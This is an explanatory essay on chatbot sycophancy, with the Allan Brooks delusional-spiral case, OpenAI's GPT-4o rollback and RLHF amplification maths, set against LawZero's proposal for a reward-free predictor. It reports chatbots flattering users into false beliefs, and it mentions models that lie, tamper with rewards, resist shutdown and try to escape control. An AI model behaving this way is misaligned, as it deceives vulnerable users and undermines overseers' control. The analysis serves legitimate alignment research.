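# User approval and engagement as hidden goals in chat models, and what they imply for reward-free predictive AI

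## Approval signals, agency and reward-free prediction

In language models, sycophancy means affirming a user's stated or implied view, or flattering the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Safety researchers have seen it in chatbots from several companies. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have also linked it to delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user grows more confident of a false belief as the chatbot affirms it. One explanation is that companies train models partly on whether people like the answers, and may choose between versions by whether people keep using them. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he founded, argue that training a model to please people gives it goals that nobody intended. As a remedy, they propose an AI that only predicts and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers.

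In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over 21 days he spent 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. These figures come from DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, the syndicated text of a New York Times investigation for which Brooks shared his whole chat history. Michigan Public (2026), carrying a later NPR report, also reports that it began with a question about pi, and that Brooks had until then mostly asked ChatGPT about things like his dog and his weight.

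ChatGPT did little in those three weeks beyond putting text on Brooks's screen, though it also wrote computer programs and generated a picture of a force-field vest. The puzzle is why a product for answering questions kept giving the same wrong, flattering answer to the same question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 similar cases that a group called the Human Line Project has documented, and reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths. This count includes only known cases, so it is little help in estimating the rate among users. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

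### From text prediction to a released product

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing until it gives high probability to the words that come next. The resulting model can continue a recipe or an argument, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. All later training is called post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process in some detail.

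OpenAI first collects ideal responses, some from human writers and some from existing models, and trains the base model to imitate them. In the reward training that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI says it considers many things when choosing the signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight relative to the others.

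An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. An accurate but deflating answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for being liked, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average and liking has a weight of 0.2, the accurate answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. The flattering answer wins once that weight exceeds about 0.36. At a weight of 0.5, it wins by 0.75 to 0.60, even though accuracy still counts for half of the score and nobody decided to reward flattery.

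OpenAI then tests the candidate model. It runs the model on fixed sets of questions, has experts chat with it, checks it for safety problems, and gives it to a small number of real users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with users. Staff then decide whether to launch it. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates, each with new post-training, to GPT-4o, which was a main model in ChatGPT at the time.

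Approval signals, meaning data on whether people liked a response, enter this sequence at two points. The first is reward training, where the signals come from hired raters or directly from the public. For example, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The second is the A/B test, where the company looks at thumbs ratings and at which of two side-by-side answers people prefer.

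Engagement signals are data on whether people keep using the product, such as conversation length or return visits. According to OpenAI, its A/B tests also look at "usage patterns", so these signals can affect which models it releases. The company does not name usage among its reward signals, though its list is open-ended. But release decisions also exert selection pressure. If a company always launches the version that is better at keeping people using it, then after enough rounds its models will be good at this, even if no training run ever rewarded them for it. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, told reporters in an article carried by DT Next that the company optimizes ChatGPT for retention and not for engagement, meaning that it wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours. Both count as engagement signals here because they measure use rather than liking.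 Vallone did not specify at which stage the optimization happens.

Approval and engagement are different signals, though much writing on chatbots conflates them. Someone who gets a good answer about a sick dog may click thumbs-up and not come back for a month, while someone else may return every night to a conversation that frightens them. Brooks did something close to this. After ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable", he told a friend to forget everything and went on chatting. Approval is given to a single reply, so it should favor replies that feel good immediately, whereas engagement builds over hours or weeks and could favor suspense as well. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who read parts of the Brooks transcript, suspected that its cliffhangers might come from optimizing for engagement. He also suggested that the model might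 have picked up the arcs of thrillers and film scripts from its training text, which would require no reward. Chandra and colleagues name both approval and engagement as sources of sycophancy, because users tend to give agreeable replies good feedback and to engage more with agreeable bots. It will therefore rarely be possible to tell from a flattering transcript alone which of the two was responsible.

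### What a chatbot without tools can do

In the AI industry, an "agent" usually means a system with tools and permission to keep working alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older idea in decision theory, that an agent is something that makes choices. It splits agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence to pose the loss-of-control dangers they worry about. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system, including what it can say to people. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal; a chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.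 Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most of these dangers. In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) more cautiously expect that removing one component "substantially reduces" the risk.

A chatbot with no tools has more affordances than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI in a sealed computer environment has some, because it can interact with its human operators, and a public chatbot has far more people to talk to. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate wide affordances with a language model that can send emails because it has internet access. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT reached people by email without that access. It drafted warnings about the supposed threat to encryption, and Brooks sent them to security professionals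 and government agencies, including the National Security Agency. He also telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and bought a subscription when he reached the limits of the free version. Several of his friends came to share the belief.

It is less clear how autonomous ChatGPT was. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* separates explicit agency, where engineers wrap a model in a loop that keeps prompting it until a task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. ChatGPT had no such loop and could respond only when Brooks sent a message. But the transcript runs to more than 5,000 exchanges, so in practice Brooks kept prompting it as a loop would.

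Acting through people still has limits. Only one of the people Brooks wrote to replied, a mathematician who asked for proof. Brooks stopped believing the story when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to zero. A program that can send its own emails does not need a willing and persuaded human at every step. Even so, low affordances seem a poor reason to call a chatbot harmless. Intelligence is not in much doubt either, so most of the disagreement is about goal-directedness.

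Whether a chatbot has user approval as a goal depends largely on how one defines a goal. Bengio and colleagues use a broad definition, under which even a classifier that artificially gives one category double weight has a preference. A language model that only models human text has none, they write, but typically acquires goal-directedness through instruction tuning and reward training on human feedback. By that standard, almost any approval-trained chatbot has a preference simply because of how it was trained. A stricter standard requires that a system reliably produce outputs because of the outcome they bring about, and change them when another output would serve that outcome better. A chatbot can be tested against this standard, and could fail if it has only a habit of agreeing.

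Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that, in each round, picks the reply that most raises the user's belief in the opinion the user has just voiced. Simulated users drifted into near-certainty about falsehoods, even though the chatbot was designed only to validate them in the moment and was not designed to convince them of anything in particular or to produce a delusion later. If real chatbots work like this, "the model wanted Brooks deluded" is the wrong description, though "the model was optimizing for Brooks's approval" may turn out to be a fair one.

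### A question goes in and a probability comes out

Bengio and LawZero propose an alternative called Scientist AI. Its central component is a reward-free predictor, a system trained only to estimate what is true or likely and never scored on what its answers cause. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the output as Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that statement y is true in context x. Training is supposed to bring Q close to a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by updating prior beliefs on a fixed body of data. Ordinary language models also calculate probabilities, but these are the chances that certain words come next, not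 that a claim is true. To keep the writers' motives and the users' reactions out of Q, LawZero relies on contextualization, which turns "X" in the training text into "this source claimed X", and on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a model's answers never influence which model training produces. If Brooks had put his claim about encryption to an accurate predictor of this kind, it would have returned a very low probability and no list of famous people without degrees. LawZero was still building the system in March 2026.

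### The argument in five steps

LawZero makes its case across several papers and posts, mostly to address dangers larger than flattery. Here is the argument in order, applied to delusional spirals.

1. Chatbots have harmed people without tools or autonomy. *Three readings of harm from chat-only systems* examines what such cases can establish.
2. Approval or engagement signals caused the harmful behavior. Four sections test this: *How rewarding user approval increases agreement*, *Sycophancy before and after reward training*, *How engagement and retention select models*, and *How chatbots come to reinforce delusions*.
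3. A system shaped by such signals is goal-directed in the sense that matters for safety. The test comes in *Whether approval-trained models pursue approval as a goal*.
4. A predictor trained without those signals would lack that goal. See *Whether a reward-free predictor would avoid these harms*.
5. The cases therefore support building such a predictor. *What the evidence supports and what would settle the dispute* takes up this conclusion.

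The claim about harm is the least contested, but some questions remain open even in the case of Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble. Vasan called the chatbot an accelerant, which allows for other causes.

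The claim about causes is the most important, and LawZero's own theory complicates it. Bengio and colleagues trace implicit agency to two sources. A model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, and reward training then amplifies the problem by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. If imitation causes much of the sycophancy, a company could drop every approval signal and still have a sycophantic model. The length of the conversation may matter as well. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compared chatbots to improvisers who stay in the scene. The reporters ran a small test of this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the exchange. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Yet when Gemini was given Brooks's story in a single opening message, it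 rejected the story at once. Changing the context was therefore enough to reverse Gemini's answer, whatever approval training had done to it.

LawZero states categorically that sycophancy is "a special case of implicit agency". Under the low bar for goal-directedness, this is true almost by definition, and it becomes a substantial claim only under the stricter bar. LawZero's argument needs the stricter bar because a mere habit of agreement gives little reason to expect the deception and self-preservation that LawZero fears from more capable systems.

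Scientist AI removes the reward for pleasing people, but it also removes most of what a chatbot can say, since its predictor returns a probability where ChatGPT returned more than a million words of encouragement. Bengio and colleagues limit both on purpose, for redundancy, which is sensible engineering. But because both change at once, a predictor that never drew anyone into a spiral would not by itself show that reward had caused the spirals with chatbots. A better test would be a chatbot that talks as freely as ChatGPT but was made without any approval or engagement signal.

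Bengio and colleagues published the Scientist AI plan in February 2025, three months before Brooks asked about pi, because they were worried about losing control to superhuman agents. Delusional spirals are relevant to the plan only if they arise from the same mechanism as that loss of control, and even then they are an early and much milder instance of it.

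## Three readings of harm from chat-only systems

People who agree on what happened to Brooks can still disagree about what it means for AI that only predicts. Bengio and LawZero treat sycophancy as an early case of the hidden goals that a reward-free predictor would lack. Critics of such proposals can reply that ChatGPT also did little except answer questions. Others may think the cases provide almost no evidence about predictors, because a chatbot can habitually agree with users without having any goal.

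### Sycophancy as an early sign of hidden goals

In the simplest version of his argument, Bengio compares a chatbot to an actor. He said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) that actors can imitate people and please them. Current training teaches chatbots to do both, first to imitate people from text and then to please them from human feedback. Bengio would rather train an AI that works like a psychologist, who listens to what people say and tries to work out why they said it.

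In his example, a job candidate tells an interviewer "I agree with you". The candidate may mean it, or may just want the job. A model that imitates people learns that candidates say this to interviewers, and outputs the same words when the context calls for them. The psychologist notes only that the candidate said it, and keeps both explanations open.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues posit that sycophancy shares a single root cause, implicit agency, with much more alarming behavior, including deception, self-preservation and resistance to being shut down. They argue that imitation and reward together create a selection pressure toward outputs that "implicitly steer the world" instead of simply answering the question. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the danger as systems that "quietly become goal-directed".

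Bengio and colleagues (2025) use Goodhart's law to explain why a reward for pleasing people would get worse as models improve. The law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to give sound advice might use the user's approval as a practical stand-in. Early in training, the same changes improve both, because users dislike rude or incoherent answers. Once those answers are gone, approval can rise without the advice improving. Some of the remaining ways to raise approval make the advice worse, and a more capable model is better at finding them. On this view, flattery is an example of Goodhart's law at a stage when the stakes are still fairly low.

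Bengio complained on a podcast in December 2025 that chatbots were useless for honest feedback because they always said something positive, and that he got more honest responses by lying to the chatbot. "If it knows it's me, it wants to please me," he explained, according to Panda's *'It is sycophantic, it's going to lie,' said AI godfather Yoshua Bengio* (2025). He called this "a real example of misalignment". The change in responses is suggestive, because a system that aimed to please would adjust its answers to what it knew about the person asking. But a model that merely imitated people would do the same, since people are gentler when they give feedback to an author than when they discuss a stranger's work.

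Bengio proposed Scientist AI mainly for reasons other than sycophancy. His abstract for *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine learning conference, cites models that cheat, lie, hack computers and try to escape control. It doesn't mention sycophancy by name, but it describes Scientist AI as "trying to understand the world rather than trying to imitate or please us". Honesty connects sycophancy to the larger problem of losing control of AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Brooks also kept asking for honesty, so his case is relevant to both problems if honesty would also keep a superhuman system under control.

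Sycophancy appeared in an ordinary product, without researchers contriving a scenario to elicit it. In his 2025 talk, Bengio presented several examples of models that lied or tried to avoid replacement, but acknowledged that these came from controlled experiments. This difference is probably the best reason to take sycophancy seriously as evidence about training, even for someone who doubts that it is a small-scale version of an AI takeover.

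### Imitation without reward

One reading attributes the harm to the training text, which would make these cases evidence against predictors. Human writing is full of flatterers, loyal friends and mentors who recognize a neglected genius, and a model can learn these roles without any approval signal. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this argument to LawZero. It argues that the system would be hard to train without human data, but that training on such data would again produce a model able to play "a potentially malicious character".

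A later section, *Sycophancy before and after reward training*, covers the evidence on whether base models flatter. Studies of this kind test models that write text, not predictors that estimate whether a claim is true, so we can only infer from them how Scientist AI would behave. That inference is weaker than it looks because Bengio and colleagues also distrust imitation and propose contextualization for that reason. If imitation causes most sycophancy, a proposal to keep today's chatbots and drop the reward training would fail, but a proposal that changes how the system learns from text would not, provided the change works.

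The objection is stronger against LawZero's short-term plan. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose to begin by fine-tuning an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm. Only the long-term version would be trained from scratch, which they say "avoids human-imitating tendencies". Until then, the guardrail would retain whatever the existing model had learned from people.

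### Does a model of human text have goals?

The same paper seems to contradict itself on this point. In discussing imitation, Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI trained on human text will absorb "the full range of human goals", especially self-preservation and power-seeking. Yet when they explain how they would keep Scientist AI free of agency, they write that a language model trained on human text "is not goal-directed", and that Scientist AI, like a pre-trained language model, does not act to bring about a state it prefers. If such models do absorb human goals, the comparison gives little reassurance that Scientist AI would be free of them.

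A hypothetical example helps reconcile the two passages. A user writes, "I think I've discovered a new kind of mathematics." A base model assigns 70% probability to continuations in which the other person is impressed and 30% to ones in which they raise objections. This is a neutral estimate of what people write, since it would be 70% whether impressed replies helped users or ruined them. But a chatbot has to reply, so the software picks one continuation at random according to these probabilities, and seven times out of ten the user sees an impressed reply. If the kind of person who writes such replies would try to keep the friendship going, the lines that follow will include those attempts.

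The estimate therefore has no goal, though the character who speaks may have several. Bengio and colleagues make much the same point in separate passages. They write that a prompt can supply goals to an untuned model, and that the output is then a sample of what a person with those goals would have written. The model may also infer a goal that the prompt never mentions.

This reading allows both passages to be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' claim that dangerous AI needs all three components of agency. They classify a base model as having no goal-directedness, so it should not be able to pose the dangers they describe, yet they plainly think it can pose the ones that come from imitation. The claim works only if one looks for goals in the whole system, including the prompt, the random choice of words and the growing transcript, and not just in the network. They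 also say that a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of it, and the transcript of a chat with thousands of exchanges could serve as one.

The comparison with a base model is reassuring for Scientist AI only as long as nobody uses the predictor to hold conversations. Its designers want it to return a number, which removes the random choice of a character. They also want that number to measure how likely a claim is to be true. This probably matters more, because even a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether most people would call Brooks's idea brilliant would not have helped him.

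### Tools, oracles and the person who decides

Long before ChatGPT, people argued about whether an AI would be safe if it only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the optimistic case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the plan itself. He thought a very advanced AI could also work as a tool, calculating which action best served some aim and explaining the result and the alternatives to a person.

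Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were less comfortable with the idea. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, also from 2012, they judged that an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, would be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, in part because it could manipulate the people who talked to it. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive. The operators hide randomly chosen answers from everyone and reward the oracle only for those, based on how well they match what then happens. The oracle gets no reward for influencing readers, because nobody sees the answers that are scored. This method is a precursor of consequence-invariant training, but it still uses a reward, made independent of the answer's effect on readers, whereas LawZero wants no such reward.

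Brooks's experience seems to support the pessimists. Karnofsky's safeguard was a human who reads the advice and decides what to do, and Brooks was free to ignore ChatGPT at every step. The safeguard failed because the advice had gradually changed the judgment of the person who was supposed to check it. Nobody designed the case as a test of oracles, and those who documented it were writing about chatbots, so this too is an inference, but it seems a fair one against the view that a system is safe just because it only outputs text.

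*AI Scientists*, a 2023 blog post by Bengio, described his idea in terms close to Karnofsky's. It proposed systems that would put forward scientific theories without acting in the world or having any goals. The absence of goals is now the part that matters. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that even a pure question-answerer affects the world through its users' decisions, and that an oracle that maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. In their 2026 paper, they reply that earlier researchers mostly wanted to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, while LawZero wants to train one that is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The underlying principle, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, is that understanding, however deep, "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

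ChatGPT does not test that principle, because OpenAI had trained it partly on whether people liked its answers. It was an oracle only in the sense that it mostly produced text. The cases therefore count against relying on narrow affordances, one of the two protections in LawZero's design, but not against the other.

One version of the objection needs no hidden goal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a system that is asked how to cure cancer and honestly lists a series of steps, one of which is to build an agent that will do the job. The answer is dangerous even though the system has no goal that favors it. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the predictor check such answers for likely harm, and they admit that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse. This objection fits delusional spirals poorly, because Brooks's trouble came from false answers and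 the answer in the cancer example is true.

### Will approval come back through the market?

Others accept that a reward-free predictor would be safer but doubt that anyone would leave it that way. The best-known precursor to this argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern argued that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. An agent is worth more to its owner because it doesn't have to wait for a slow human to approve each step. It will also become more intelligent because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power.

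The forum critic of Scientist AI also argues that observations alone cannot show whether one thing causes another. A system that never acts must therefore get its causal assumptions from elsewhere, the critic says, and laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. A commenter replied that such assumptions are not hard to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The critic answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

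Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, said the biggest practical objection had until recently been that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one". Bengio answered that a predictor is useful right away as a monitor for other companies' agents, because judging whether an action is dangerous takes only a prediction. Later, he said, developers could build an agent from the predictor by asking how probable it is that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He thinks the result might even be more capable than current models. Wiblin was skeptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale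 model would cost billions.

The argument so far is about agents, but it extends fairly easily to sycophancy. Suppose a company sells a chat assistant built on an honest predictor. The assistant needs a layer that turns probabilities into conversation, and the company will want to know which version of that layer customers like. It could leave the predictor alone, run A/B tests on the rest, and end up with a conversational layer that flatters users. Bengio's recipe for an agent might not prevent this either. If the user's goal is to feel encouraged, an accurate predictor would be good at identifying the most encouraging reply. The goal would at least be written down where an auditor could find it, and the separate safety goal might rule out the worst replies.

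Bengio and colleagues know about this pressure, and wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and countries was already selecting for more agentic AI. In their 2026 paper, they add that training the predictor itself on feedback from its interactions "leaves the setting analyzed here". The proposal therefore requires that the predictor not be trained this way, and a company that wants to please its customers has a standing reason to break that condition. This seems to be the most serious argument against the proposal, because it holds even if everything LawZero says about training is right.

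### Reward without a goal

Perhaps the cases are the wrong kind of evidence. The alignment researcher Alex Turner gave the theoretical grounds for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about reinforcement learning in general. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The network need not represent the number at all, so Turner argued that saying a system trained with reward wants reward misdescribes what reward does.

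In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a trash can. The network has been processing trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its responses to them. When the AI later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button.

Bengio and colleagues tell almost the opposite story in the 2025 paper. A trainer rewards a bear cub with fish for doing tricks. The cub grows into a grizzly, realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, and loses interest in tricks. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would likewise take control of its own reward, and that this would be the correct lesson to draw from its training. They cite a proof by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that, under mild assumptions, the optimal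 policy is to tamper with the reward.

But the bear analogy assumes what Turner disputes, because the bear liked fish before anyone trained it. The proof is about the policy that would score highest, while training finds one that scored well in the situations it encountered. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a case that fits Turner's account. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. However, the bear argument is about much smarter systems, which could reason about where their past rewards came from, and Bengio and colleagues cite weak forms of reward tampering by frontier models in engineered scenarios.

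Turner's argument, applied to chatbots, suggests a modest account of sycophancy. Users liked replies that agreed with them, so training strengthened whatever produced those replies, which may have been only a tendency to affirm the last thing the user said. A model with that tendency would keep agreeing even when a particular user would clearly have preferred disagreement. This habit falls under what Bengio, in his 2025 talk, called mistakes, which might kill someone. He distinguished these from harmful intentions, which he considers the crucial danger because getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions.

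Turner's argument does not fully support that conclusion, though. The trash-collecting AI may well have the goal of getting trash into cans, and a chatbot might likewise come to aim for a contented user without aiming for thumbs-up clicks. Bengio and colleagues suggest inferring intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that behavior without a goal would almost never reach. Agreement fails this test, because a program that replied "brilliant" to everything would achieve it. Keeping a doubtful man convinced for three weeks seems like stronger evidence of a goal, but it may not require one, since validation alone was enough to produce false certainty in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

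The distinction between a habit and a goal matters less for users than for theorists. If approval training instilled the habit, removing the approval signal should weaken it either way. Only the larger inference about superhuman systems depends on the distinction. Turner's reasoning is even partly reassuring for LawZero. If training on reward does not make a system want reward, then training on prediction error should not make it want low error, so an oracle is less likely to rearrange the world to make it more predictable.

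The users' own vulnerability almost certainly explains part of the harm too. Bengio and colleagues describe sycophancy as harmful to "psychologically vulnerable users", and the psychiatrist who read much of Brooks's chat called the chatbot an accelerant. Someone who is isolated or manic can find confirmation in a forum or a horoscope, and might take a probability of 0.02 to mean that there is still a chance. This makes it impossible to work out the chatbot's share of the harm from the number of cases alone. But vulnerability is hard to accept as the complete explanation, because Brooks kept asking whether the story was real, and an accurate answer at any of those points could have led him to stop believing it.

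### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about what causes the behavior. If approval or engagement signals are the main cause, removing them is a remedy, and the cases support some form of reward-free training. If imitation is the main cause, a predictor must also avoid learning to talk like its sources. If long conversations and vulnerable users explain most of the harm, a different training objective would help less than its advocates hope.

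A chatbot that changed its tactics whenever flattery stopped working, rather than flattering regardless, would be real evidence for implicit agency. But the sycophancy caused by approval training is quite possibly only a habit, not a goal. If so, LawZero has a good argument for honest chatbots but a weak one for its fears about superintelligence.

It is easier for a company to leave approval out of the training data than to keep out selection altogether. Developers choose between versions, watch their customers and respond to competitors, and any of these can reward a model for its effects on people.

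The last question is whether the proposed design avoids the problem even if everyone follows the rules. That depends on whether contextualization separates what is true from what people say, and whether an honest probability would help someone in Brooks's position. Chatbot transcripts can't settle either point because no chatbot was built that way.

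## How rewarding user approval increases agreement

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

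The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not explain what that signal measured. OpenAI had probably used thumbs ratings in training before. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, it describes them as a normal way of teaching its models and admits that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

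Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no pre-release evaluation tracked it, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage it. The fixed evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the users' approval. It later called this decision "the wrong call". User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the model. *How engagement and retention select models* discusses this second role.

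The episode is limited evidence that rewarding approval causes sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company says only that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift, and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It could have isolated the effect of the thumbs signal by training the same update without it and comparing how often the two versions endorsed false claims, but it reports no such test. It did test each change separately, but those tests probably couldn't have identified the cause, since its release process included no sycophancy evaluation.

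Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May, after the rollback, so the withdrawn update can't explain why ChatGPT agreed with him for three weeks. The cause was presumably present in a version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

### How a reward changes a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out theoretically when reward training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They begin with a model that has not yet had reward training and gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π₀(y | x). They call this the base policy, but "starting model" is a safer name because it need not be a base model. In their experiments, it had already learned to imitate sample answers.

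A reward function r(x, y) then gives each response a score. Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward without straying too far from the old ones. The cost of straying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, divided by a number β. A large β makes straying cheap, so β represents how hard training pushes toward reward. The best solution has a simple form:

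π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π*(y | x) is the probability of the response after training, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results.

Shapira and colleagues prove from this formula that agreement with a user's false belief rises exactly when exp(β × r) is larger on average for the starting model's agreeing responses than for its correcting ones. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The increase in agreement equals the covariance between A and exp(β × r) among the starting model's responses, divided by Z(x).

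Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1 and every correcting response gets 0. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 2. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 54% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second.

| Agreement before reward training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
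| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reward therefore amplifies a tendency that the model already has. At β = 2, the same reward that makes a wavering model mostly sycophantic leaves a model that nearly always corrects its users sycophantic only 7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes. That confidence gives some protection on well-known facts, but probably much less on judgments such as whether a user's theory is brilliant.

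The protection also depends on how hard the company trains the model, because a 1% tendency grows to 60% at β = 5. The bottom row is a limiting case, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The formula doesn't show where the original 30% came from, which is the subject of *Sycophancy before and after reward training*.

The values of β mean little on their own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. How much training changes the agreement rate depends on the total advantage that all the reward signals together give to agreement. This helps explain OpenAI's claim that several harmless-looking changes did damage in combination. In an invented case with β = 2, a primary signal gives corrections an advantage of 0.5, which lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. If the company halves that advantage, agreement ends at 21%. If it keeps the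 primary signal at full strength but adds a thumbs signal that favors agreement by 0.5, the two cancel and agreement stays at 30%. Neither change alone makes the model more sycophantic than it was before reward training, but together they raise agreement to 41%.

Real rewards vary from one response to the next, so more training does not always increase agreement. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while most corrections score 0 but one in ten is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak training pressure favors agreement, which rises from 30% to 34% at β = 0.5. At β = 2, the few excellent corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 7%. Shapira and colleagues describe this reversal in general terms. Because of it, comparing average rewards reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when training pressure is weak.

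### From raters' choices to the reward

Companies usually learn part of the reward from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A separate reward model, also called a preference model, learns to give scores that predict these picks. Let r(x, y) be the score for response y to prompt x. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer y.

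If raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, for example, agreement gets an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 5, that is enough to raise a model's agreement from 30% to 76%, which is higher than the raters' 60%.

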